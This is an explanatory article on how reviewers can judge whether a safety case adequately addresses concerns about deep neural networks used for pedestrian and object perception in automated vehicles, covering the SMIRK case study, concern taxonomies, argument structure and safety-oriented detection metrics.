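# Deciding when a safety case sufficiently addresses a concern about a deep perception network

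## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Some systems that now need one use a deep neural network for perception. This is a layered machine learning model that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In a car, a perception network turns camera or other sensor data into descriptions of the surroundings, such as the positions of pedestrians. Engineers know a good deal about how these networks fail. They call the underlying causes safety concerns, and a measure against one of them, such as extra testing or a monitor that runs while the car drives, a mitigation. Reviewers have no agreed rule for deciding when the mitigations are enough.

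*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system built for a driving simulator, and presents a complete safety case for the network it uses to detect pedestrians. Radar first picks up an object ahead. If the car would reach it in under four seconds, the network decides from a camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. If the network detects one, a second network and a few simple rules screen out implausible inputs before the car brakes at full power. In the final test, on 208,884 images, the detector alone found 97.9% of the pedestrians. It found 84% in the 1,031 images where the pedestrian touched the edge of the frame while entering or leaving the camera's view.

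The team required the detector to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it missed 0.18% across all such images. It missed 16% in the edge-of-frame images, which would fail the same limit if it were applied to them separately. However, these images make up 0.5% of the test, and a pedestrian at the edge of one frame may be in plain view a few frames later, so it is debatable whether the limit should apply to them. Someone stepping in from the side may also be exactly the person the brake is meant to protect. What would justify a reviewer in concluding that the developers have dealt with this weakness?

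Cars on sale have weaknesses of the same kind. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit track (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, arranged like those on road workers' clothing. A rising average can hide such weaknesses. In tests by the American motorists' association AAA, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, but the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection (*AAA*, a news item in AASHTO Journal).

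### How developers train and test a perception network

A developer starts with a dataset of N examples (x_i, y_i), where x_i is an image and y_i is its label, the correct answer, usually a set of boxes drawn around the objects. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, so that the correct answers become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

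The network learns correlations between pixels and boxes. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) stress in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that it learns no semantic or causal relationships, so its weak points may not be where a person would look for them.

SMIRK's detector is YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf network with about 7.5 million parameters, and all its images came from the simulator. The team split the images by person, training the network on three simulated adults and using a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker who did not appear in the training images for the final test.

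To score a detector, a tester compares predicted boxes with true ones. SMIRK's testers counted a detection as correct if the area the two boxes shared was at least half of the area they covered together. Recall is the share of the objects present that the network detects, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct. The network gives each box a confidence score, and the system ignores boxes that score below a cut-off the developer picks (0.448 in SMIRK). With a lower cut-off, the system detects more pedestrians but also produces more false detections. The standard summary measure, mean average precision (mAP), averages precision over levels of recall and then over object classes.

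According to statistical learning theory, a test score predicts performance on the road only if the training images, the test images and the images encountered in use are independent samples from one probability distribution, as Willers and colleagues point out. Driving data fit this condition poorly because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, the rarest dangerous situations may never appear during data collection, and next year's vehicles will look different.

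### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of claims, an argument that connects them, evidence for the lowest-level claims, and assumptions that apply to the whole case. SMIRK's top requirement is that the system shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The argument treats the "if" half, which concerns missed pedestrians, separately from the "only if" half, which concerns ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rate ghost braking as possibly fatal because the driver could not counteract it. From each half, the argument derives numerical limits that the network must meet, including the 7% limit on misses and a limit of one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. Each limit is a threshold, the value a measurement must satisfy for a claim to count as met.

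The evidence consists of items such as test results, data logs and inspection records. The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing the safety of machine learning components, which calls for 34 items. The steps between claims matter as much as the items. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) takes up a suggestion by the computer scientist John Rushby that those steps should be deductive, so that if the lower claims hold, the upper one must. Generalising from a sample then happens only at the bottom, where a claim rests directly on evidence, so a reviewer knows where to look for doubts about it.

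The main assumption is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. SMIRK's is narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. Even so, its safety case is large. The IIHS dummy crossing at night is outside this domain, so the SMIRK case doesn't address it. Developers can always remove a weakness from the argument by narrowing the domain. This is legitimate if something keeps the vehicle inside the narrower domain, and a reviewer should ask what does.

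### From a concern to a hazard

A perception network can overlook a pedestrian even when its code runs as written on sound hardware. ISO 26262, the older automotive standard for malfunctions, does not cover this case. A later standard, ISO 21448, deals with systems that are dangerous even though nothing in them has malfunctioned. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) fits safety concerns into ISO 21448's model of cause and effect.

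1. A safety concern, such as a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input, is present from development.
2. It gives rise to a functional insufficiency, a limitation of a component that works as built but can still produce a dangerous output.
3. A triggering condition, meaning some circumstance in the world, turns the limitation into an actual error. In their example it is a patch that an attacker has designed to fool the network.
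4. The network's output is wrong. It misses a stop sign.
5. The vehicle may then behave hazardously by failing to stop.

The last step does not always happen. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that meets an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops. Other parts of the system, such as a second sensor, can also break the chain. The residual risk is the risk that remains after all the mitigations, and the safety case has to show that it is acceptable.

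Tracing a known failure backwards along the chain is much harder. With the reflective strips, IIHS could see the triggering condition and the hazardous behaviour from the trackside, but the rest of the chain is guesswork. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024), which reports the same trials, suggests that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms "too brittle". These diagnoses call for different remedies. Adding a thousand images of reflective clothing to the training data might fix the problem on the test track, but if the fault lay in the camera, it might fix nothing. One reason Abrecht and colleagues give for working from concerns rather than wrong outputs is that very different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different mitigations.

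### Nine concerns, later fourteen

In 2020, Willers and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch listed nine concerns. They defined a concern as an underlying issue that may harm safety, either because it can cause a functional insufficiency or because it can make safety hard to assess. Four years later another Bosch team, with two of the same authors, revised the list after discussion with engineers. The revised list has fourteen concerns. The team kept six of the original concerns essentially as they were, extended three and added two.

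| Concern in 2020 | What goes wrong | Concern or concerns in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution is a poor approximation of the real world | Development data leave out or misrepresent parts of what the system will meet | Limited specifiability of the operational design domain; insufficient coverage of it; data biases; domain mismatch |
| Distributional shift over time | The world changes after training, as when electric scooters appear | Unchanged |
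| Incomprehensible behaviour | Nobody can trace how the network reaches an output | Incomprehensibility |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Dangerous cases are too rare to collect by chance | Unknown predictions for rare cases |
| Unreliable confidence information | The network gives high confidence scores to wrong answers | Uncertainty quantification challenges |
| Brittleness | Small input changes, natural or malicious, alter the output | Brittleness |
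| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Test scores come out too high | Leakage in the development cycle |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Wrong labels corrupt both the training and the test | Insufficient labelling quality |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Scores count harmless and dangerous errors alike | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation |
| (none) | Choices in training, such as the loss function, have unnoticed side effects | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process |
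| (none) | What developers intend, what they specify and what the network does come apart | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation |

Abrecht and colleagues sort the fourteen concerns by whether they originate in the open world, the data, the network itself, or its analysis and evaluation. This helps to assign work, since a data team can be responsible for label quality but not for changes in what pedestrians wear. Their definition of a concern is narrower than the 2020 one. It makes every concern a source of functional insufficiency, which does not fit some entries on their own list. For example, a metric that counts all misses alike does not by itself make a network miss anybody, but it lets a dangerous miss go unnoticed. The 2020 wording covers both concerns that cause errors and concerns that hide them. The difference matters to a reviewer because a developer addresses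 the first kind by reducing the errors and the second by producing better evidence.

The concerns also overlap. The 2024 paper acknowledges this and treats it as harmless, since one mitigation can then serve several concerns. But it also means that the person who must sign off does not have fourteen independent findings, even when all fourteen concerns are marked as addressed. For example, if the test images leaked into training, the scores used to address brittleness and rare cases are suspect as well.

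### The open question

Willers and colleagues match each concern with possible mitigations, but conclude that it is still "an open question when a specific safety concern is sufficiently mitigated". One reason they give is that many mitigation methods have parameters with no single correct value. The other is that even when a method yields a performance figure, the threshold between safe and unsafe "cannot be obtained analytically in many cases". They propose gathering experience and settling practices and thresholds through standardisation.

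Borg and colleagues restate that second quotation without the qualification in its last three words, saying flatly that safety cannot be determined analytically through accuracy metrics. The original, weaker claim has held up better. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) took a lane-centring system for American highways and required that the probability of the car leaving its safe area stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derived requirements that the lane-detecting network have recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995. They had to assume a constant speed, a fixed lane width, no overtaking and a particular way for errors to persist from frame to frame. A reviewer may dispute any of those assumptions, but the thresholds were derived, so it would be wrong to tell developers that such a derivation is never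 possible.

The question is still open, however. The lane study derived its thresholds from a model of the road, the car and the errors, and somebody has to build and defend such a model for each function. Simon Burton and Sepeedeh Shahbeigi, who co-wrote that study, took a wider view within weeks. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine why safety arguments for autonomous AI-based systems remain uncertain. They hold that gaps in assurance must close before such systems can match the integrity of conventional ones, and claim only that their proposed extensions to conventional methods, combined in one framework, may partly narrow those gaps.

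### Accuracy, safety and a convincing argument

The decision is difficult partly because people treat three questions as one: whether the network is accurate, whether the system is safe, and whether the argument is convincing. A yes to any one of them does not guarantee a yes to the others.

Tests of SMIRK show the difference between the first two. In 25 simulated encounters on a collision course, the network always recognised the pedestrian at the first possible frame and the car always braked, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of these runs, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely reduced its speed. The system still met its requirement as written, because it started braking. Conversely, testers recorded false detections where the network had drawn a loose box around a distant child, although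 braking for that child would have been right.

So neither a perfect score nor a poor one establishes what will happen on the road. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety score for object and lane detection because systems with high precision and recall may still make misdetections that could lead to severe accidents. Salay and colleagues show how wide the gap between detector performance and vehicle safety can be in a safety case, using two sample claims from an earlier template. The first is that an automated vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence, and the second is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template did not address how the detection rate affects the crash rate. The same miss can be hazardous close to the car and benign far away, so connecting the two rates requires considering the driving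 situation in which each miss occurs.

Whether an argument convinces depends on assurance confidence, which is how strongly the argument and the evidence justify believing a claim. This is distinct from the performance that the claim asserts. Engineers from a company that had taken no part in developing SMIRK's network ran its final tests, on images the developers had not used. Their independence did not change the recall figure, but it gives a reader more reason to believe it. Other features of the same case lower confidence. For example, the team took its 93% accuracy requirement from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. A reader can accept every count in the test report and still doubt that 93% was the right requirement. Testing more images of the same kind would not remove that doubt, which is one reason to agree with Bloomfield and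 Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

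## Stating a concern as a claim that evidence could refute

No test result could contradict the claim "brittleness is addressed", because it doesn't specify which network it covers, which changes to the input count, or how much performance the network may lose. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, doesn't help, because it describes robustness as maintaining the intended level of performance "under any circumstances", which no test could establish. To close the concern, a developer has to replace the claim with one that a test could refute.

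In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) state concerns as claims that evidence could refute, using the example of a driverless regional train. Its track detector is a network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. They break each concern down into goals, and each goal into requirements that are either true or false. The claim about brittleness can be developed in five steps using their approach.

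1. The claim needs an object. Here it is one trained version of the track detector, without the software that later checks its output. Retraining produces a new object, and the old results no longer settle the claim.
2. It needs a set of conditions. The team derived six from the train's operational design domain: sensor noise, adverse lighting, dust or droplets on the lens and similar faults, adverse weather, partly hidden track, and geometrical distortion.
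3. It needs a quantity. The team chose the overlap between predicted and true track (shared area divided by combined area), averaged over the test images.
4. It needs a threshold for each condition, which should reflect how likely and how severe that condition is.
5. It needs a list of assumptions. Real images of every condition are scarce, so the team proposes altering ordinary ones, for example by changing the brightness. The claim then assumes that the altered images affect the network as real glare or darkness would.

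If PI is the performance measure, D_i the set of images showing condition i, and v_i the threshold for it, the claim is

$$PI(D_i) \ge v_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Because the threshold applies to each of the six conditions, one poor result refutes the claim. If the threshold applied to the average, good results under sensor noise could hide the detector's failure to keep the track when there is dust on the lens.

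This treatment does not cover the whole concern. Brittleness also includes vulnerability to deliberate attacks, which Schnitzer and colleagues exclude because the train's risk analysis rated them as negligibly likely. That exclusion rests on a written argument that a team of experts must approve. Evidence about attackers could refute the argument, but robustness tests could not. Willers and colleagues, writing about cars, take attacks more seriously because someone can alter the road scene with a sticker, without hacking into any vehicle. Two developers could therefore both report that they have addressed brittleness when one has tested against attacks and the other has only argued that attacks are negligibly likely.

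A requirement can also be easy to check but prove little. One of the train requirements is that a human inspector has reviewed more than a stated percentage of the labels. Records can show whether this was done, but not how many labels are correct. Schnitzer and colleagues pair this requirement with an experiment in which developers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted ones, then compare the two.

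### Drawing the argument

A safety case contains many such claims, and a reviewer needs to see how they fit together. Engineers often draw them as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), for which the reference is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal in GSN is a claim. A strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution points to evidence. Context and assumption nodes hold whatever the claims depend on. For the track detector, the tree might look like this:

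- **Goal:** the track detector is sufficiently robust to natural variation within its operational design domain.
  - **Context:** the specification of that domain and the version of the detector.
  - **Assumption:** altered images affect the detector as the real conditions would.
  - **Strategy:** argue over each listed condition, then over conditions missing from the list.
    - **Goal:** under sensor noise, the average overlap is at least v₁. **Solution:** the test report for sensor noise.
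    - Five more goals of the same form, each with its own test report.
    - **Goal:** a search for unlisted conditions has found none that takes the detector below its threshold. **Solution:** the report of that search.

The strategy deserves as much attention as the test reports. A reviewer should ask whether all the lower goals could be true while the upper one is false. That is possible here because the detector might cope with fog and a dirty lens when each occurs alone but fail when they occur together, and none of the six tests covers combinations.

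### Five mitigations for one concern

Willers and colleagues list five mitigations for brittleness. Developers can make the network report reliable confidence information, specify which attacks they will defend against and add defences, test the network, analyse the results in depth during development, and keep updating the network after release. The list also has five mitigations for rare critical situations and one for poor labelling. It does not show how much each mitigation contributes or which combination would be enough, so a concern with all five mitigations in place may be less well addressed than a concern with one.

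The five cannot be added up, because they do different things. Testing may reveal that the network misses pedestrians in fog, but the network will keep missing them until someone acts on the result. Reliable confidence information does not correct the errors, but it lets the rest of the system give more weight to another sensor. Defences change the network itself, sometimes for the worse. Abrecht and colleagues note that training against attacks can lower performance on ordinary images or weaken robustness to some natural disturbances. Willers and colleagues also cite three kinds of defence that other researchers defeated soon after publication.

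Safety standards for conventional software avoid the problem with tables that prescribe measures according to how critical a function is. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, say that new measures for AI should be as effective as the traditional ones at the same level of criticality. They also observe that the standards define no metrics for effectiveness, so a developer has no agreed way to show that a new measure is as effective.

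### What each kind of evidence contributes

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, places each mitigation in a causal chain. The chain extends the one in ISO 21448 back to the causes of an insufficiency, such as a shortage of certain training examples, and forward to post-processing. Post-processing may catch the network's error, for instance by detecting that a pedestrian has vanished implausibly between frames. If it doesn't, the system fails. Burton sorts the evidence into four categories.

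| Category | Example for brittleness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | Share of representative inputs on which the system breaks its requirement | Triggers too rare to appear in the test |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Size of disturbance the network tolerates before its output is wrong | Whether such errors become dangerous failures |
| Operation-time measures | Share of missed objects that a comparison with radar reveals | Objects that radar misses too |
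| Design-time measures | Training on disturbed images | Whether the training worked, which only the other evidence can show |

The requirement itself takes the form of a contract: for every input that meets stated assumptions, the output meets stated guarantees. Nobody can check every input, so Burton settles for a minimum probability, AC, that the guarantees hold. The whole argument then has the form

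$$\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n}\left(E_k \ge VT_k \;\wedge\; OT_k \ge DC_k\right)\;\Rightarrow_{\text{ind}}\; 1-\lambda \ge AC.$$

For each property k, such as robustness to noise, E_k is the measured value and VT_k is its target. OT_k is the share of the resulting errors that operation-time measures detect, and DC_k is the share they need to detect. λ is the system's failure rate. The subscript "ind" marks an inductive step, in which the left side supports the right side without guaranteeing it. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

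The formula shows what a claim that the mitigations suffice must contain. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians and a radar check catches 90% of those misses. If every catch leads to a safe reaction, the system misses 0.1%. Adding a second check that also catches 90% lowers this to 0.01% if the two checks fail independently, but leaves it at 0.1% if they fail on the same pedestrians. Developers therefore have to measure the checks together. The formula does not supply the list of properties or their targets, and Burton acknowledges that work on safety arguments has yet to define detailed criteria for the evidence.

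Burton also rewrites the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road". The new version requires the system to detect each pedestrian within a critical range, in any sequence of N images, with a high enough detection rate and a low enough position error to avoid collisions. Burton leaves the range, N and the rates to be set for each vehicle.

### From a crash back to a missed frame

The way the vehicle uses the network's output determines what belongs in those blanks. Salay and colleagues provide a template that connects the two. Its top claim sets an upper limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash. The argument splits this probability by hazard and calculates each part as the product of three factors: how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the detector then makes a harmful sequence of errors, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. It then breaks down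 the error factor by conditions that affect perception, such as weather, and traces it to errors in single frames, which a tester can count.

In the worked example, a vehicle approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Its detector, PointPillars, finds objects in laser-scanner data at ten frames a second. If the system no longer detects the stopped car, the vehicle may stop braking.

1. From physics and simulation, the team found that in the worst case an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, leads to a collision.
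2. The tracking software remembers a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A collision therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.
3. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from ordinary scenes and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. After an allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence, these become 6.7% and 11.0%.
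4. If misses are independent from frame to frame and p is the miss rate, the probability of at least 14 misses is

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^{l}(1-p)^{55-l},$$

which gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones.

5. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total, so the combined limit is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. The team assumes one approach every 500 metres and counts every such sequence as a crash. This gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

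The last figure corresponds to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres, but it is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. Almost 90% of it comes from crowded scenes, even though the measured miss rate was lower there than elsewhere, because a sample of only 67 frames requires a large allowance for error. Collecting more crowded scenes might therefore improve this safety case more than improving the detector would.

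The independence assumption is more troubling. Salay and colleagues accept that it fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once is likely to keep missing it. If one approach in a thousand involved a car that the detector never recognises, those approaches alone would exceed the combined limit tenfold, even though the average miss rate per frame could still be about 5%.

### A missing premise

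Salay and colleagues wrote their argument as mathematics from the start. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, began with an informal one and translated it into logic. It concerned a pedestrian detector whose boxes sometimes fail to cover the whole person, so that the vehicle might treat the uncovered part as free road. Their remedy was to enlarge every predicted box by the largest factors needed anywhere in the training data, in their example 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height. The argument had two premises:

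- **E1:** the training data faithfully approximate the operational design domain.
- **E2:** on the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes.

It concluded that the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians throughout the domain. This does not follow from the stated premises, though it sounds reasonable. To prove it with a theorem prover, software that checks each logical step, the team had to add two premises. One was the formality that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The other was that the labelled box contains the actual pedestrian. Label quality is a safety concern in its own right, and here it was an unstated assumption in an argument about something else.

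The conclusion follows from the four premises, but the proof doesn't show that the premises are true. E2 is false if the detector predicts no box for even one pedestrian in the training data, because there is then no box to enlarge. E1 has a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues describe their formal version of it as extremely strong: any property relating image and output that holds throughout the training data also holds throughout the domain. Taken literally, "any property" includes being a training image, so E1 is true only if the training data already contain every image the vehicle could encounter. A realistic safety case needs a weaker premise, and its conclusion will then be a probability instead of "always".

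A confidence figure calculated from E1 and E2 alone leaves out the missing premise. Even with full confidence in both, bad labels could make the conclusion false, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a figure is at most an upper limit. The same caution applies to *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), which formalises the safety argument for an object detector in automated valet parking as a basis for computing confidence values.

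### Pedestrians that nobody can fully specify

All these claims rely on words such as "pedestrian" and "track". Willers and colleagues point out that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and that developers therefore use deep learning instead of hand-written rules. The surroundings can't be fully specified either. An operational design domain can list weather, roads and road users, but Abrecht and colleagues note that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. Two networks can therefore have the same performance but entirely different weaknesses.

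Burton's answer is to specify what the task needs: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the system must still detect one, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. This largely works, because a limit on errors does not require a definition that covers every appearance, but somebody must still decide whether each image contains a pedestrian. Much of the definition is therefore left to the labelling instructions. In an example from Schnitzer and colleagues, one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track. The same detector could pass against one set of labels and fail against the other. Similarly, if the instructions for a pedestrian detector omit wheelchair users, missing one will never count as an error.

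### Concerns that nobody has listed

Even precise claims cover only the concerns that somebody has thought of. The Bosch list has grown from nine concerns to fourteen, which suggests that it is not finished, although three of the five extra entries come from splitting one old concern. Other researchers divide the subject differently. Abrecht and colleagues discuss a list that includes inefficiency, since a late detection can do as much harm as a wrong one, but they treat speed as a property to test and not as a separate concern. *AI Hazard Management* (2023), an earlier paper by Schnitzer and other colleagues, presents its own list as preliminary.

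Abrecht and colleagues point out that every automated driving system faces unknown influences, whether or not it uses a neural network, and engineers have methods for finding more of them. One is CV-HAZOP, which both Willers and colleagues and Salay and colleagues recommend. Analysts model how a computer vision system works, then use a set of guide words to ask how each part could go wrong. People from different disciplines can review the result. Schnitzer and colleagues add a search for conditions that nobody has listed.

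These methods give good reason to expect fewer omissions than an unstructured discussion would leave, but they do not prove that none remain. A reviewer can check that the analysts applied every guide word to every part of the model, but this check will not reveal a part that is missing from the model itself. The methods also do not show how much risk is left. Schnitzer and colleagues accept that it is hard to show that their list of conditions is complete, that information can get lost when they break a concern into goals, and that addressing every concern gives no estimate of the probability of harm.

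Salay and colleagues add a separate claim that the risk from hazards the analysis missed is below a limit. They suggest basing the limit on an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers all but 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This assumes that automated vehicles will crash in the same situations as human drivers, but a perception network may fail in situations that people handle easily. Their worked example covers only one hazard, so they leave the limit as a symbol and give no value for the total risk.

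## Choosing a measurement that reflects danger

A claim that a test could refute needs a quantity, and for an object detector the usual choices are precision, recall and mean average precision. All of them depend on when a predicted box counts as correct. Testers normally decide this by overlap, as SMIRK's did, and call the measure intersection over union (IoU). For a predicted box D and a true box G, it is

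$$IoU = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}.$$

A detection is correct if its IoU reaches a set value, commonly 0.5 or 0.7. The tester then counts correct detections (TP), false detections (FP) and missed objects (FN), and calculates

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

P is precision, R is recall, and the F1-score combines them into one number. Average precision covers every confidence cut-off instead of one. For an object class c, it is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean over all N classes:

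$$AP_c = \int_0^1 P_c(R)\,dR, \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} AP_c.$$

### What the standard scores leave out

IoU ignores the direction of an error. Suppose a parked car is 4.5 metres long and the detector places a box of the right size one metre too near or too far away. Either way, the overlap is 3.5 metres out of 5.5, so the IoU is 0.64. A box that is too near makes the vehicle brake slightly early, but one that is too far away makes the planning software treat the nearest metre of the parked car as free road. Both boxes count as correct at a threshold of 0.5, and both fail at 0.7, where each adds one missed car and one false detection to the totals.

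Recall does not depend on which objects the detector missed. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss almost certainly has no effect on safety, but it lowers recall as much as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car. They conclude that standard scores make a network look less safe than it is. Standard scores can also make a network look safer than it is, if its misses are concentrated close to the car.

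Precision has the same fault, because a one-frame false detection beside the road lowers it as much as a one-frame false detection in the car's own lane.

mAP also averages performance over many cut-offs, although the finished system runs at just one, such as SMIRK's 0.448. It gives every class the same weight, so better detection of trucks can offset worse detection of pedestrians. Benchmarks also calculate it differently. Pascal VOC samples the precision-recall curve at 11 levels of recall, while Waymo uses every point. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, cite surveys that found more than ten variants, and warn that developers could tune the settings to get better figures. Anyone who reports mAP in a safety case therefore has to specify which variant they used.

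### Two detectors with the same recall

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If it takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 23 \text{ metres}.$$

Now take two invented detectors, tested on the same 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 are within that distance.

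| | Pedestrians | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 23 metres | 1,000 | 20 | 400 |
| Beyond 23 metres | 9,000 | 480 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Recall, all pedestrians | | 95% | 95% |
| Recall within 23 metres | | 98% | 60% |

If the two also produce the same number of false detections, their precision and F1-score are identical. But when detector A misses someone 60 metres away, the car has more than two seconds left to detect the person in time to stop. When detector B misses someone standing in the road 20 metres away, the car can no longer avoid a collision by braking alone. If it first detects that person at 15 metres, it will still be moving at about 35 km/h when it reaches them.

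The simplest remedy is to report recall separately for pedestrians within the stopping distance, which is 10 metres at 30 km/h and 78 metres at 100 km/h with the same reaction time and braking. Distance is only a rough guide to danger, because a pedestrian 15 metres ahead may be walking along the pavement while another 40 metres ahead may be running towards the road. How long a miss lasts also matters, since tracking software can compensate for a short one. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that use more information about the scene.

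### Scoring where the box lies

The 2022 paper by Liao and colleagues starts with a requirement stated in words. From the vehicle's point of view, each predicted box must completely cover the real object and be no farther away than the object. A planner that relies on such boxes should react at least as safely as if it knew the true positions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns this requirement into a score in four steps.

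1. They project the predicted and the true box onto the image plane and calculate the share of the true box that the predicted one covers. They call this share IoGT, for intersection over ground truth. Unlike IoU, it does not fall when the predicted box is too large.
2. They view both boxes from above and compare three points on each: the point closest to the vehicle and the visible corners at the far left and right. If g_i and p_i are the distances to the true and the predicted points, the distance score is

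$$ADR = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3} \min\left(1, \frac{g_i}{p_i}\right)\right)^{1/3}.$$

3. They multiply the two into a score called USC, for "uncompromising spatial constraints". Averaging it over the detected objects in each class, and then over classes, gives mAUSC.
4. They average this with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), the standard score for nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes:

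$$\text{NDS-USC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{NDS} + \text{mAUSC}\right).$$

The second step uses "max" in the 2026 paper and "min" in the 2022 version. Only "min" fits the description, because with "max" a box that is too far away would never lower the score.

mAP makes up half of NDS and therefore has a weight of one quarter in NDS-USC. The other half of NDS measures how accurately the detector estimates position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. NDS matches objects by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU.

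Suppose the rear of the parked car in the example is 20 metres ahead. A box one metre too near has a USC of 1, because it covers the car and is no farther away than the car. A box one metre too far away has a USC of roughly 0.86. Both boxes had an IoU of 0.64.

A useless detector could easily satisfy the requirement alone. Liao and colleagues point out that a detector that placed every box directly in front of the vehicle would count as safe, but the vehicle could not go anywhere. They therefore keep the accuracy scores alongside the safety score.

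NDS-USC has a more serious limitation for a safety case. It corrects the fault in IoU but not the one in recall, because USC applies only to objects that the detector has found. A complete miss affects NDS-USC only through NDS, which does not consider how far away the missed object was. Detectors A and B therefore get the same NDS-USC if they place their boxes equally well on the pedestrians they find and their confidence scores and false detections also match.

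### Scoring how hard the car would have to brake

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) deal with complete misses directly in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They measure how much effort it would take to avoid a collision, and they treat missed objects and phantom objects separately because the consequences differ.

For a missed object, they calculate the braking the vehicle would need at each moment, and keep the highest value reached while the miss lasts. They call it the Maximum Deceleration Rate. For an object moving at constant speed, the required braking is

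$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_{react})},$$

where Δv is the closing speed, R is the distance and t_react is a reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Their own tests cover cars and trucks, but the formula also works for a pedestrian standing in the path of a car at 50 km/h.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Braking needed | Severity band of Kaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
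| 60 metres | 1.7 m/s² | Safe (below 2) |
| 40 metres | 2.7 m/s² | Moderate (2 to 4) |
| 23 metres | 5.1 m/s² | Critical (4 to 6) |
| 15 metres | 8.9 m/s² | Imminent (above 6) |

This separates detector A from detector B, and it does so in a unit that a brake engineer can check.

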